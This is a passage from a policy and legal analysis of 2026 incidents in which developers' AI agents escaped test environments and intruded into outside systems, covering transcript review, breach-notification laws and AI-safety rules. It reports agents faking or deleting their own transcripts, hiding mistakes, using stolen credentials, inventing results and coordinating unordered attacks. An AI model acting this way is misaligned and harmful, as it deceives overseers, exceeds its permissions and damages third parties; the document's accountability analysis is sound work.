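Agents may also interfere with the record. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, and had successfully tested a way to fake some entries. The agents wrongly expected the automated scorer to check how they had solved the task. Another OpenAI model left notes telling its future self to conceal mistakes, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). Anthropic, by contrast, found no attempt at concealment in its four cases.

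An agent can also exaggerate in its account of what it did. One of OpenAI's models used exposed credentials without authorisation to look for earnings figures, failed to find them and invented some. An investigator who believed its answer would have wrongly concluded that the model had obtained the figures.

Network records are a good check on the transcript, provided that the agent cannot access them. They show whether a connection took place, when, to which address and usually how much data moved. If a connection has no matching command in the transcript, the transcript may be incomplete or a background program may have made the connection. A claimed download with no matching traffic probably failed or never happened. Encryption usually hides the contents of the traffic, so network records are most useful when read alongside the transcript.

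### The developer's conflict of interest

The company that caused an intrusion usually holds the best evidence of it. It decides which runs to search, how suspicious a run must look before a person reads it, and whether the result counts as an incident. Each of these choices can spare it embarrassment, legal claims or a halt to its work, even if nobody hides anything on purpose. The company can most easily avoid a bad finding by not searching at all. Lowenstein Sandler makes this point about log retention, which it says achieves little if no one reviews the logs.

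Developers' record in 2026 is mixed. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", and its new reporting framework is voluntary, so it can still withhold cases. But it is also spending heavily on a search that keeps producing unfavorable findings. Anthropic replaced its July explanation, which largely blamed the test set-up, with one more critical of its own models. Both companies chose to publish, however, and others may have found intrusions and said nothing.

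Outsiders can check some of this from public traces. Transluce, for example, gave OpenAI details of its agents' activity on US government sites. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Asymmetric Security counted 55 websites from which agents had obtained data, most of it public, between March and September.

A list like that could help test a developer's review. If outsiders independently found 50 affected organisations and the developer's review had found 40 of them, a reasonable guess would be that the review had found about 80% of all affected organisations. That estimate would probably be too high, because intrusions that leave public traces are easier for everyone to find, but it wouldn't rely solely on the developer's own assessment.

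### Outside review, confidentiality and cost

Some evidence is available only inside the company. Wijk and colleagues found from OpenAI's transcripts that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board and that 700 of them had joined the attack.

OpenAI set the dates in scope for the review. The reviewers took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for their experiments. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The visit was planned for two days but grew to six, partly because the reviewers reported that their set of transcripts was incomplete and OpenAI then gave them a fuller one. That improved the evidence, but it also showed how much a reviewer depends on what the company hands over. OpenAI separately engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. This can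 catch errors, though an adviser that a company engages is less independent than a reviewer who takes no payment from it.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. The agreement was useful even before METR reported anything, because preparing the transcripts exposed the January intrusion. A developer that knows someone else will check the transcripts also has a good reason to make the set complete.

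Confidentiality is a serious objection to such reviews, because transcripts can contain stolen credentials, personal data, working attack methods and details of unreleased models. Anthropic published one of its transcripts but held back others to protect the affected organisations. Irregular wants companies to agree on rules for sharing transcripts before an incident, so that they don't have to negotiate them while an organisation waits for answers. Having reviewers read the transcripts on the developer's premises solves much of the problem, but the affected organisation may still object to another party seeing its data, so the developer should ask.

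Common rules for keeping records would also make review easier. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco, has proposed that members disclose certain agent incidents and keep detailed records of them, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

A reviewer could check the developer's search without repeating it, which weakens the objection that no nonprofit could afford $500,000 a day. In the worked example, the full reading discarded about 9,900 false alarms and ten real intrusions. A reviewer who read 2,000 of those discarded transcripts, chosen at random, would have nearly a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten. The reviewer could also plant test cases and see whether the developer's search returned them, without reading any other transcripts.

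## Deciding who must notify under breach and cyber-incident laws

Breach and cyber-incident laws place the duty to notify mostly on whoever holds the data or runs the system. That suits an ordinary break-in, where the victim finds out and the criminal won't come forward. But when the intruder is a developer's own agent, the developer may be the only party that knows, because it found the intrusion in its transcripts. In that case the developer can have no duty to notify, because the duty falls on the affected organisation, which doesn't know about the intrusion.

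The table compares seven regimes as they stood in autumn 2026. AI-safety rules and liability law can bind the developer separately.

| Regime | Who must report | Trigger | Clock starts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | The controller of the data | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Controller becomes aware | 72 hours | Data protection authority |
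| GDPR, Article 34 | The controller of the data | Breach likely to cause a high risk to people | Controller becomes aware | Without undue delay | The people affected |
| California Civil Code | Business that owns or licenses the data | Unauthorised person acquires residents' unencrypted personal information | Discovery or notification | 30 days | Residents, and the attorney general if more than 500 are affected |
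| HIPAA (US health data) | Healthcare providers and insurers | Breach of unsecured health information, unless compromise is improbable | Discovery, or when reasonable diligence would have led to it | 60 days at most | Patients, the US health department and sometimes the media |
| Australia's Notifiable Data Breaches scheme | Federal agencies and most businesses with turnover above A$3 million | Breach likely to cause serious harm | Reasonable grounds to suspect, then to believe | 30 days to assess, then as soon as practicable | Privacy regulator and the people affected |
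| NIS2, Article 23 | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors | Significant incident | Organisation becomes aware | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller report, a month more for the final one | National cyber response team or authority |
| CIRCIA (not yet in effect) | Critical infrastructure operators | Substantial cyber incident | Reasonable belief that it occurred | 72 hours | US cyber agency, CISA |
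| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | US-listed companies | Material incident affecting their own systems or data | Company decides that it is material | 4 business days | Investors, by public filing |

### The duty follows the data or the system

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to report a breach. A processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf, must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay, according to GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*. Article 33 does not require an intruding AI agent, or the company that ran it, to tell anyone.

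The affected organisation's duty to notify does not depend on the intruder's intentions, because the legal definition covers accidental as well as unlawful breaches (*Article 33 notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*). If a developer classes an episode as misalignment, as OpenAI did with the German wiki, the affected organisation must still report the same things.

The United States has no general federal breach law, but every state has its own. California's applies to businesses that operate there and own or license personal information about its residents. A business that only stores the data for someone else must tell the owner immediately about a breach. California's law applies when an unauthorised person acquires the data, while New York's also applies when they only access it. This difference matters less with an agent, because whatever an agent reads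 usually ends up in its transcript. The developer then has a copy, which is hard to distinguish from having acquired the data.

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, presumes that unauthorised access to unsecured patient data is a breach. A hospital can rebut this by showing a low probability that the data was compromised. It has to consider who received the data, whether they viewed it and how far the hospital has reduced the risk. A developer's transcript can help show whether the agent viewed a record, and a credible written assurance of deletion is relevant to how far the risk has been reduced. The developer has no duty to the patients, but its cooperation may determine whether they are notified.

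In Australia, an organisation that suspects a serious breach must promptly assess whether it has had one. The scheme binds the entity that holds the information, so when an agent reads records on someone else's server, the server's owner normally has to notify people, describing the breach and recommending what they should do. Sparke Helmore, an Australian law firm, wrote about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents that "the provider", meaning the AI company, is generally required to give this notice, which is right if the AI company holds the leaked information. The firm also advises organisations to contact the AI company at once for more information, which they will need for their assessment whoever has to notify.

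NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive that member states put into national law, covers systems as well as personal data. It requires organisations in sectors such as energy, health, cloud computing and central government to report significant incidents, which are those that could severely disrupt the organisation's services, cause it severe financial loss, or cause considerable damage to others.

That last test may not cover a developer whose agents harm outsiders, even if the developer counts as a cloud provider, as some may, and the agent compromises the developer's own network while breaking out of a sandbox. Article 23 covers incidents that significantly affect the services an organisation provides, and a research sandbox usually isn't one of them. Where the article does apply, the developer reports to an authority, and the affected organisation hears of the report only if the authority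 passes it on.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents on Form 8-K. Its definition of an incident includes unauthorised events "conducted through" a company's information systems, including systems the company uses but doesn't own. That wording seems to fit the case of Meta, a listed developer whose model attacked another company from a contractor's test environment. However, the event must also jeopardise the listed company's systems or the information in them, so the definition excludes an agent that damages only a third party's server.

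### Pending changes in the EU and the United States

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. Controllers would have 96 hours instead of 72 to report a breach, and would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, according to LexBlog (2025). McDermott's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms* notes that the new threshold for telling the regulator would match the one for telling the people affected. The EU's data protection bodies supported both changes in a joint opinion of February 2026, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

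Neither change is law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council wants each country to have its own entry point for incident reports, whereas the Commission had proposed one for the whole EU. Final negotiations can start only when the European Parliament also has a position, and *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business lobby Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that splits in the largest party group had paused the Parliament's work.

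The higher threshold would matter more than the extra day. Suppose a developer's agent reads a firm's list of customer names and addresses, and the developer deletes its copy. The firm could reasonably find some risk to its customers but not a high one. It would have to tell the regulator under current law but not under the proposal, so the regulator would lose its chance to notice that the same developer's agents had read data from many such firms.

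The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) passed in 2022, but its reporting duties depend on a final rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA missed its statutory deadline for the rule and then aimed for September 2026 (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). It sent the rule to the White House on 1 October, with the reporting deadlines fixed but the scope still open (Paubox, *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House*, 2026). The White House was still reviewing it on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, reporting under the act is voluntary.

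The act's exclusion for security testing covers incidents that someone causes in good faith at the specific request of the system's owner. It does not cover incidents caused by an agent that gets out of a test and into another system, even if the developer meant no harm, because that system's owner never asked for a test.

### What "aware" means

Most of these deadlines depend on what an organisation knows. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considers a controller aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. A controller that receives a tip may take a short time to check it, and the 72 hours don't run during the check. But it has to start checking promptly, and it can't postpone awareness by ignoring the tip. If the tip comes with clear evidence of a breach, the board considers the controller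 aware at once.

A tip from any source can start the process, whether it is a developer's email, a journalist's call or a message from a researcher who found an agent's traces. The Commission has adopted almost the same test of awareness under NIS2 for cloud companies and some other digital services.

Other regimes set the starting point earlier or later. California's 30 days run from "discovery or notification", which allows for an organisation learning of a breach from someone else. HIPAA also counts a breach as discovered on the first day the hospital would have known of it with reasonable diligence. If a hospital left a developer's warning unread for a week, that week might therefore count towards its notification period. Employees' knowledge counts as the hospital's own, but the knowledge of whoever committed the breach does not, so the developer's knowledge does not start the period.

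In Australia, an organisation with reasonable grounds to suspect a serious breach must assess it, taking all reasonable steps to finish within 30 days. It must notify once it has reasonable grounds to believe that a serious breach has occurred. The SEC's deadline starts running latest, when the company decides that an incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must not unreasonably delay that decision after discovering the incident.

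A developer can therefore influence another organisation's deadline by choosing when to notify it and how much evidence to include. OpenAI said it was notifying organisations "as we verify cases that meet our disclosure criteria" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). OpenAI wrote those criteria itself. No organisation's deadline starts for a case that OpenAI hasn't yet verified or that doesn't meet its criteria.

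An organisation that receives such a message has to assess for itself whether it has something to report. *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI cautioned that a notification from it did not automatically indicate a significant security incident. The recipient should record when the message arrived, when staff read it and when they became reasonably certain. It needn't wait for complete information, since the GDPR allows reporting in stages.

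### The 53 ChatGPT images

A developer has the ordinary duties of a data holder when its agents leak its own users' data. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its training and testing systems had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. The sites didn't list the images publicly, but anyone with a link to an image could presumably open it. Mills described this as the first publicly known case of OpenAI's agents mishandling user data.

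*OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the agents apparently got the images from OpenAI's stored training data. The users had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data. OpenAI excluded data from business accounts unless an administrator had opted in.

OpenAI said it could not link the images to accounts. Constantin explains that the company removes account details before training, and a filter then removes names, contact details and account numbers. By the time of the announcement, hosting providers had taken down most of the images, and OpenAI was still trying to get the rest removed. The company would not tell Reuters when the agents had posted the images or whether the images showed real people.

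Whether the GDPR applies depends partly on that last point. Removing the account details doesn't make a photograph anonymous if someone could recognise the person in it, and a scanned letter can identify its author. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the anonymised data might still contain personal details. If even one of the images identified someone whose data the GDPR protects, posting it was very likely a personal data breach.

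OpenAI would be the controller here, because it decided to keep the images and train on them. ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* reported that the company had made its Irish subsidiary the provider of ChatGPT in the European Economic Area. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) shows that Ireland's regulator handled a complaint about that subsidiary that began in the Netherlands. Any report would therefore most likely go to the Irish regulator. The 72-hour reporting deadline would run from when OpenAI learned of the breach, so the date the agents posted the images would not show whether a report was late.

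The duty to inform users still applies when they can't be identified. If a breach is likely to cause a high risk and contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort, Article 34 requires a public communication that informs them equally effectively. OpenAI's announcement reached the public, but users can't tell from a count of 53 images whether theirs are among them. OpenAI could have described the types of image and when users uploaded them, or offered to check pictures that users sent in, without republishing the images.

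California's breach law would probably not cover most of the images. It covers a name combined with certain other data, such as a driving licence number or medical information, and it also covers online login details. An ordinary photograph doesn't count as biometric data unless someone uses or stores it for facial recognition. But a legible picture of a driving licence might qualify, so OpenAI would have to check what each image shows before ruling out a duty to notify.

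### Other duties of the developer

An agent's transcript can contain personal data that the agent copied from a stranger's system. The developer may not know this at first, but it stores the transcript, controls access to it and may train on it. This could make the developer a controller of the copied data. Its best counterargument is that it never decided to collect the data, but that becomes much weaker once staff find the data and choose to keep it, even for a good reason such as preserving evidence.

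If the developer becomes a controller of the copy and the transcript then leaks, the developer has its own breach to report. The original intrusion is different because it breached the affected organisation's security while that organisation held the data. California's rule for businesses that store data they don't own is similar. If a developer found stolen customer logins in a transcript and an outsider then took them from it, the developer would have to tell the owner immediately. But the rule doesn't clearly cover the developer's own agent originally taking the logins.

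The GDPR's transparency rules may require more than its breach rules. Under Article 14, a controller that gets personal data from someone other than the person concerned must normally inform that person within a month, with exceptions that include cases where doing so would take disproportionate effort. This could oblige a developer to contact people whose records its agent had copied, though it is uncertain how a regulator would apply the article to a transcript. The GDPR might not apply to a test that a US company ran in the United States, unless the test was part of the work of a European office or was related to services the company offers people in the EU.

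A developer that handles a client's data as a processor under the GDPR, or as a business associate under HIPAA, must report a breach to the client, which then decides whom else to tell. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told Axios it was plausible that an agent working for a business could reveal sensitive information it had access to. The client would have a contract and a legal right to hear about it, while a stranger whose server the same agent broke into would have neither.

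A listed developer can have a duty to inform investors even though the affected organisation learns nothing. If agents had seized control of the developer's own servers before attacking anyone else, Item 1.05 could apply to that part of the incident. The developer would still have to judge whether it was material, considering lawsuits and damage to its reputation as well as repair costs. An intrusion that ruined a small victim could easily be immaterial to a very large company. Securities law may also require disclosure in other cases, such as when an earlier statement about safety had become misleading, but all of these rules protect investors.

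### Personal records at an EU firm

Suppose an agent reads 2,000 customer records at a German retailer on 1 March 2026. The records contain names, addresses and past orders. The developer finds the transcript on 1 June and writes to the retailer at 10 a.m. on Monday 15 June.

If the message includes a few of the copied records, the retailer should regard itself as aware on Monday morning, and its deadline is 10 a.m. on Thursday. If the message says only that an agent "may have accessed a server", the retailer needs to check its logs. If it confirms the access at 2 p.m. on Tuesday, its deadline is 2 p.m. on Friday, 28 hours later than with the fuller message. By Monday, the intrusion is 106 days old, and the developer has known about it for 14 days without missing any deadline in Article 33.

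The retailer must report to its regulator unless a risk to its customers is unlikely. Even a list of orders can pose a risk, since orders from a pharmacy can reveal an illness. The retailer must tell the customers only if the risk is high. It can consider where the data went, since a developer that has locked the transcript away poses less danger than a criminal who sells data. But the retailer cannot verify that the transcript is locked away, so it should ask who could read it, whether the developer trained on it, and whether the agent sent the data anywhere else.

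The retailer must keep a record of the breach whether or not it notifies the authority, as Thomas Helbing's *Notification to the Supervisory Authority (Article 33 GDPR)* explains. NIS2 would require a separate report only if the incident were significant and the retailer were in a listed sector, as a large online marketplace might be.

### Aggregate statistics at a public agency

Suppose an agent gets past an access control at a public health agency and downloads unpublished totals of hospital visits by region. The privacy laws in the table don't require anyone to report the break-in, because the totals contain no personal data. The Services Australia case came close to this, since OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed personal information.

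Before accepting that conclusion, the agency should check whether the totals could identify anyone and whether the agent accessed more data than it downloaded. A total can identify someone if the group is small enough, for instance when a table shows one patient with a rare disease in a village. The agency can rule out wider access only by checking its own logs. In Australia, a federal agency with reasonable grounds to suspect a serious breach would have to carry out the assessment, even if the developer had already said the data was harmless.

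Cybersecurity rules may still apply. An agency in an EU member state's central government is probably subject to NIS2, but reading statistics is unlikely to disrupt its services or cause considerable damage. US federal agencies must separately report security incidents to CISA, whether or not personal data is involved. These rules keep the government informed but don't bind the developer, and a small local body may have no duty to report.

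### Credentials from a small US company

In the last example, an agent takes credentials from a private software company with 12 employees in California. The company's duties depend on whose credentials they are. If the agent took customers' email addresses along with readable passwords for online accounts, the company must notify those who live in California within 30 days. It must not send the notice to an email account whose login the agent took, because an intruder might read it.

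If the agent took only the company's own cloud access keys, the breach law doesn't apply, since the keys aren't personal information. The company isn't listed, so it has nothing to file with the SEC. If the keys open systems where the company stores a client's data, it may have to tell the client, and it should then check what the agent did with the keys. Even once CIRCIA takes effect, it is unlikely to require the company to report the theft unless the company runs critical infrastructure that the final rule covers.

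The company won't replace keys it doesn't know are compromised, so they keep working until someone tells it. The developer could prevent further harm with one email, yet none of the seven regimes requires it to send one. This situation is plausible, since OpenAI reported that agents in evaluations unrelated to Hugging Face had accessed "a few accounts" with credentials that someone had left exposed.

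| | EU retailer's customer records | Public agency's statistics | Small US company's credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected organisation must notify | The regulator, unless a risk is unlikely; customers if the risk is high | Probably no one under privacy law, but perhaps a government cyber agency | Californian customers if their logins were readable; possibly clients |
| Developer must notify the affected organisation | No | No | No |
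| Developer may have another duty | To inform the customers, if it controls the copied records | None under these laws | To report a later leak of the logins from its transcripts |

### The evaluation contractor

A contractor that runs the test environment often has more direct access to the evidence than the developer, but these laws require even less of it. If the contractor keeps logs on the developer's behalf and they contain personal data that an agent copied, it is probably the developer's processor. After a breach of those logs, it would have to tell the developer but not the affected organisation. If the contractor decides for itself how to use the data, for example to improve its own tests, it may become a controller with duties like the developer's.

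When the contractor holds no personal data, its contract determines whom it must tell. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their agreements with model providers, evaluation vendors and sandbox platforms require notice of incidents that begin at a vendor and reach the company. This advice helps a developer or its customers, but not the owner of a website that happens to share a name with a fictional target, because that owner has no agreement with any of these companies.

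The developer can still write such a duty into its contract with the contractor. The contract could require the contractor to report any unexpected outside connection within a day, preserve its logs and cooperate with affected organisations. It could also let the contractor warn an affected organisation directly if the developer doesn't do so within a fixed time. Without that permission, confidentiality terms might discourage the contractor from warning an organisation whose server its test had reached.

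The European Data Protection Board considers a controller aware of a breach once its processor has told it. The contractor's knowledge therefore doesn't automatically count as the developer's, and a contractor that is slow to report can delay the start of the developer's duties. This didn't happen in Anthropic's case, because Anthropic found the intrusions before Irregular did.

### Where nobody has a duty

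In two situations, staying silent breaks none of these laws. In one, the affected organisation would have to report if it knew about the incident, but only the developer knows. This lasted 14 days in the German example, and could have lasted indefinitely if the developer had never written. Regulators can't shorten this gap by changing the reporting deadline, because the deadline doesn't start running until the organisation knows. Extending it from 72 to 96 hours adds one day to a process that began about three months after the intrusion in two of the three 2026 cases with known dwell times.

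In the other situation, the affected organisation knows about the incident but doesn't have to report it. The law may not cover what the agent took, such as source code, unpublished statistics or the company's own access keys. The organisation may also be too small to be covered. Australia, for example, exempts most businesses with a turnover of A$3 million or less. Many owners of the hobby sites that agents used in 2026 would be in this position.

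Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that weaknesses its agents had found in other companies' systems would be "their call to disclose or not", according to Oreskovic. Leaving the decision to the affected company is reasonable for a flaw it hasn't yet fixed, because publishing the flaw would help attackers. It works less well for an intrusion, since a company with no legal duty to disclose may tell no one, and neither it nor OpenAI would have to explain that choice to the company's customers.

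Breach laws may not require a developer to contact a particular affected organisation, but the developer still has good reason to do so. The organisation may have its own legal duties to people whose data the agent read, and it can't begin to meet them until someone tells it what happened.

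## Deciding what the developer owes under AI-safety rules and liability law

AI-safety rules, unlike breach laws, place duties directly on the developer. But their drafters had catastrophes in mind, and most of the 2026 intrusions did too little damage to trigger the rules. Any report the rules require goes to an authority, and none of the five rules in the table requires the developer to tell the affected organisation.

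| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Recipient | Would it have required a report of the 2026 intrusions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days | State Office of Emergency Services | Arguably for Hugging Face, probably not for the others |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The same as SB 53, had it been in force |
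| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | In force | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, under the Code | The European Commission's AI Office | Perhaps for released models, probably not for unreleased ones |
| Australia's planned law | Bill due in 2027 | Undecided | Australian government | Probably, if the law follows the government's review |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed 29 September 2026 | None | The company's own board committee | No |

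### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, these developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

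An event is a critical safety incident if it fits any of these descriptions:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

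The agents' actions fit the act's definition of a catastrophic risk, but the harm they caused falls below its thresholds. The definition includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But the risk must be that a single incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Even 1,000 intrusions that each cost a victim $500,000 would total half that amount, and the threshold applies to each incident separately. There are no reports of physical injuries from the 2026 intrusions.

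That leaves deception, which requires no harm. The best candidate is the Hugging Face case, in which OpenAI's agents had tested a way to fake entries in their own transcripts. They were in a hacking evaluation, which invites attacks on a target but isn't designed to elicit deception of the developer. It is harder to judge whether they demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Some 700 agents coordinated an attack nobody had ordered, which suggests they did, but they were trying to get the answers to a test. If the case qualified, OpenAI's deadline was 4 August, 15 days after it discovered the attack.

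Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, so they probably don't qualify, although one involved deleted records and bulk copying of user data. This is an odd result for the affected organisation, because under this part of the definition a model can trigger a report by deceiving its developer, even if it never touches anyone else's system, but not by openly copying or deleting a third party's data.

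The duty to report a critical safety incident falls on whoever trained the model, so AISI and Irregular do not have it. If such an incident had occurred in AISI's test, Anthropic or OpenAI would have had to report it. Members of the public can also file reports, so an affected organisation could file one itself.

A report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. It doesn't have to identify the victim. The state may share reports with other parts of government, but the reports are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders won't learn whether OpenAI filed one unless the company or the state tells them. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals each year.

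Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, face a civil penalty of up to $1 million if they fail to report. That maximum is less than OpenAI spends on transcript review in two days. The same maximum applies if they break their own published safety framework, which must describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. If a developer promised in its framework to notify affected organisations, California's attorney general could therefore enforce that promise. This doesn't apply to promises made elsewhere, such as OpenAI's voluntary deadlines.

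### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition almost word for word, so it will exclude the same intrusions, but its reporting deadline is stricter. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a developer 72 hours to report after it determines, or has enough information to reasonably believe, that a critical safety incident has occurred, so a developer can't gain time by keeping its investigation open. In the Hugging Face case, the deadline would have been 23 July instead of 4 August.

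The first version of the law would have covered more events, but its wider definition never took effect. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The agents' seizure of OpenAI's internal package service in early July would plausibly have qualified, without any need to prove deception. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 but negotiated an amendment, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) dates the signing of the amendment to 27 March 2026.

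Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act gives victims no right to sue over a violation. It lets the new office consider further reporting requirements, which could include asking developers whether they have told the affected organisation. Requiring developers to tell the organisation would probably need another law.

Congress could override both states. According to the consulting firm EY, two members of the House, one from each party, released a draft in June 2026 that would create federal incident reporting and mandatory audits for frontier developers. SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law. RAISE lets developers comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, if the office has approved that standard and the developers send the office copies of their reports.

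### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its incident duty on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that includes the most capable models. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
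- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Reading a public agency's statistics fits none of these categories. Copying personal records might fit one, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. A small theft of source code would be hard to call serious harm to property.

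The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the act, is more helpful. It sets reporting deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. Each period starts when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

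The five-day category expressly includes cyberattacks, so it fits an agent's intrusion more closely than any other rule now in force. In the Hugging Face case, it would have required a report by 25 July. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code. Meta refused to sign, so for an intrusion like the one by its Muse Spark model, it faces only the act's vaguer deadline of "without undue delay".

The act also doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, which could exclude many of the 2026 cases. In the *Terms of Reference* for its review of the Medicare case, Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet describes the agent's model as "non-public", and one of Anthropic's intrusions involved an internal research model. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system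 for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that escapes a sandbox is in the real world, but nobody was running a trial there, so the exclusion may still apply.

The exclusion can arguably be read narrowly. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and the Code commits signatories to report serious incidents throughout that life. Incidents during a developer's later training and testing of a model it has already released should therefore count. However, a code of practice can't extend the act to a model that never reaches the market. If two agents broke out of the same sandbox and attacked the same company on the same day, the developer would have to report only the attack by the agent running on a released model.

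The Commission received an incident report about the German wiki, presumably from OpenAI. This shows that the reporting channel works, but not that the law required OpenAI to use it. Reports under the Code are supposed to identify the victim or affected group, unlike reports in California. The AI Office could therefore know who the victim is when the victim doesn't know about the incident, and the act doesn't require the office to tell them.

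### Australia's rapid review

The Australian government ordered its review in September, after OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet asked the reviewers what AI firms should have to report, and whether existing offences and penalties were adequate. On 10 November the government released 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but it kept the findings behind them private.

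According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), Recommendation 3 is for the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". The wording sets no minimum death toll or dollar amount, so a law that followed it would cover the Medicare intrusion regardless of what the agent had read there.

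The 18 AI review recommendations that Australia accepted set no reporting rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was firmer at the press conference. He said Australia would force AI companies to report hacks and other serious incidents, and would set up a regulator able to impose large fines (Stanciuc, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, 2026). The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027.

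The drafters will have to narrow "misaligned behaviour". Developers and researchers were already examining tens of thousands of odd episodes in September, and a regulator that received them all would struggle to find the break-ins. One workable trigger for reporting would be any access to a system outside the developer's control without its owner's permission. A developer can check a transcript for such access in a day or two, without estimating a catastrophic risk.

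The reports would also go to the government. Bot Mutiny lists six obligations that the government is considering for AI companies, which include rapid notice to the Australian government but not to anyone else whose systems an agent has entered. At Services Australia, the affected organisation was part of the government, so a report to the government would also have notified the affected organisation. A private clinic would benefit only if the government passed the warning on.

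### The White House accord

Six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Under it, companies should make sure their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord calls for four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the others.

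None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, includes reporting to an authority or notifying a victim. The companies should remediate the problems they identify. A conscientious auditor might take that to include warning the organisation an agent had broken into, but could just as reasonably take it to mean fixing the sandbox. The accord creates no legal requirement, though Trump called it morally binding. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies could use them to add a duty to notify.

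### The duty to warn of a danger one has created

General liability law doesn't depend on any of these definitions. US courts don't usually require people to rescue strangers, but they make an exception for someone whose conduct created the danger. A driver whose load falls onto a road has to take reasonable care to prevent a crash, even if the driver did nothing wrong in loading it. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of US case law, extends this to anyone who "realizes or should realize" that an earlier act has created an unreasonable risk.

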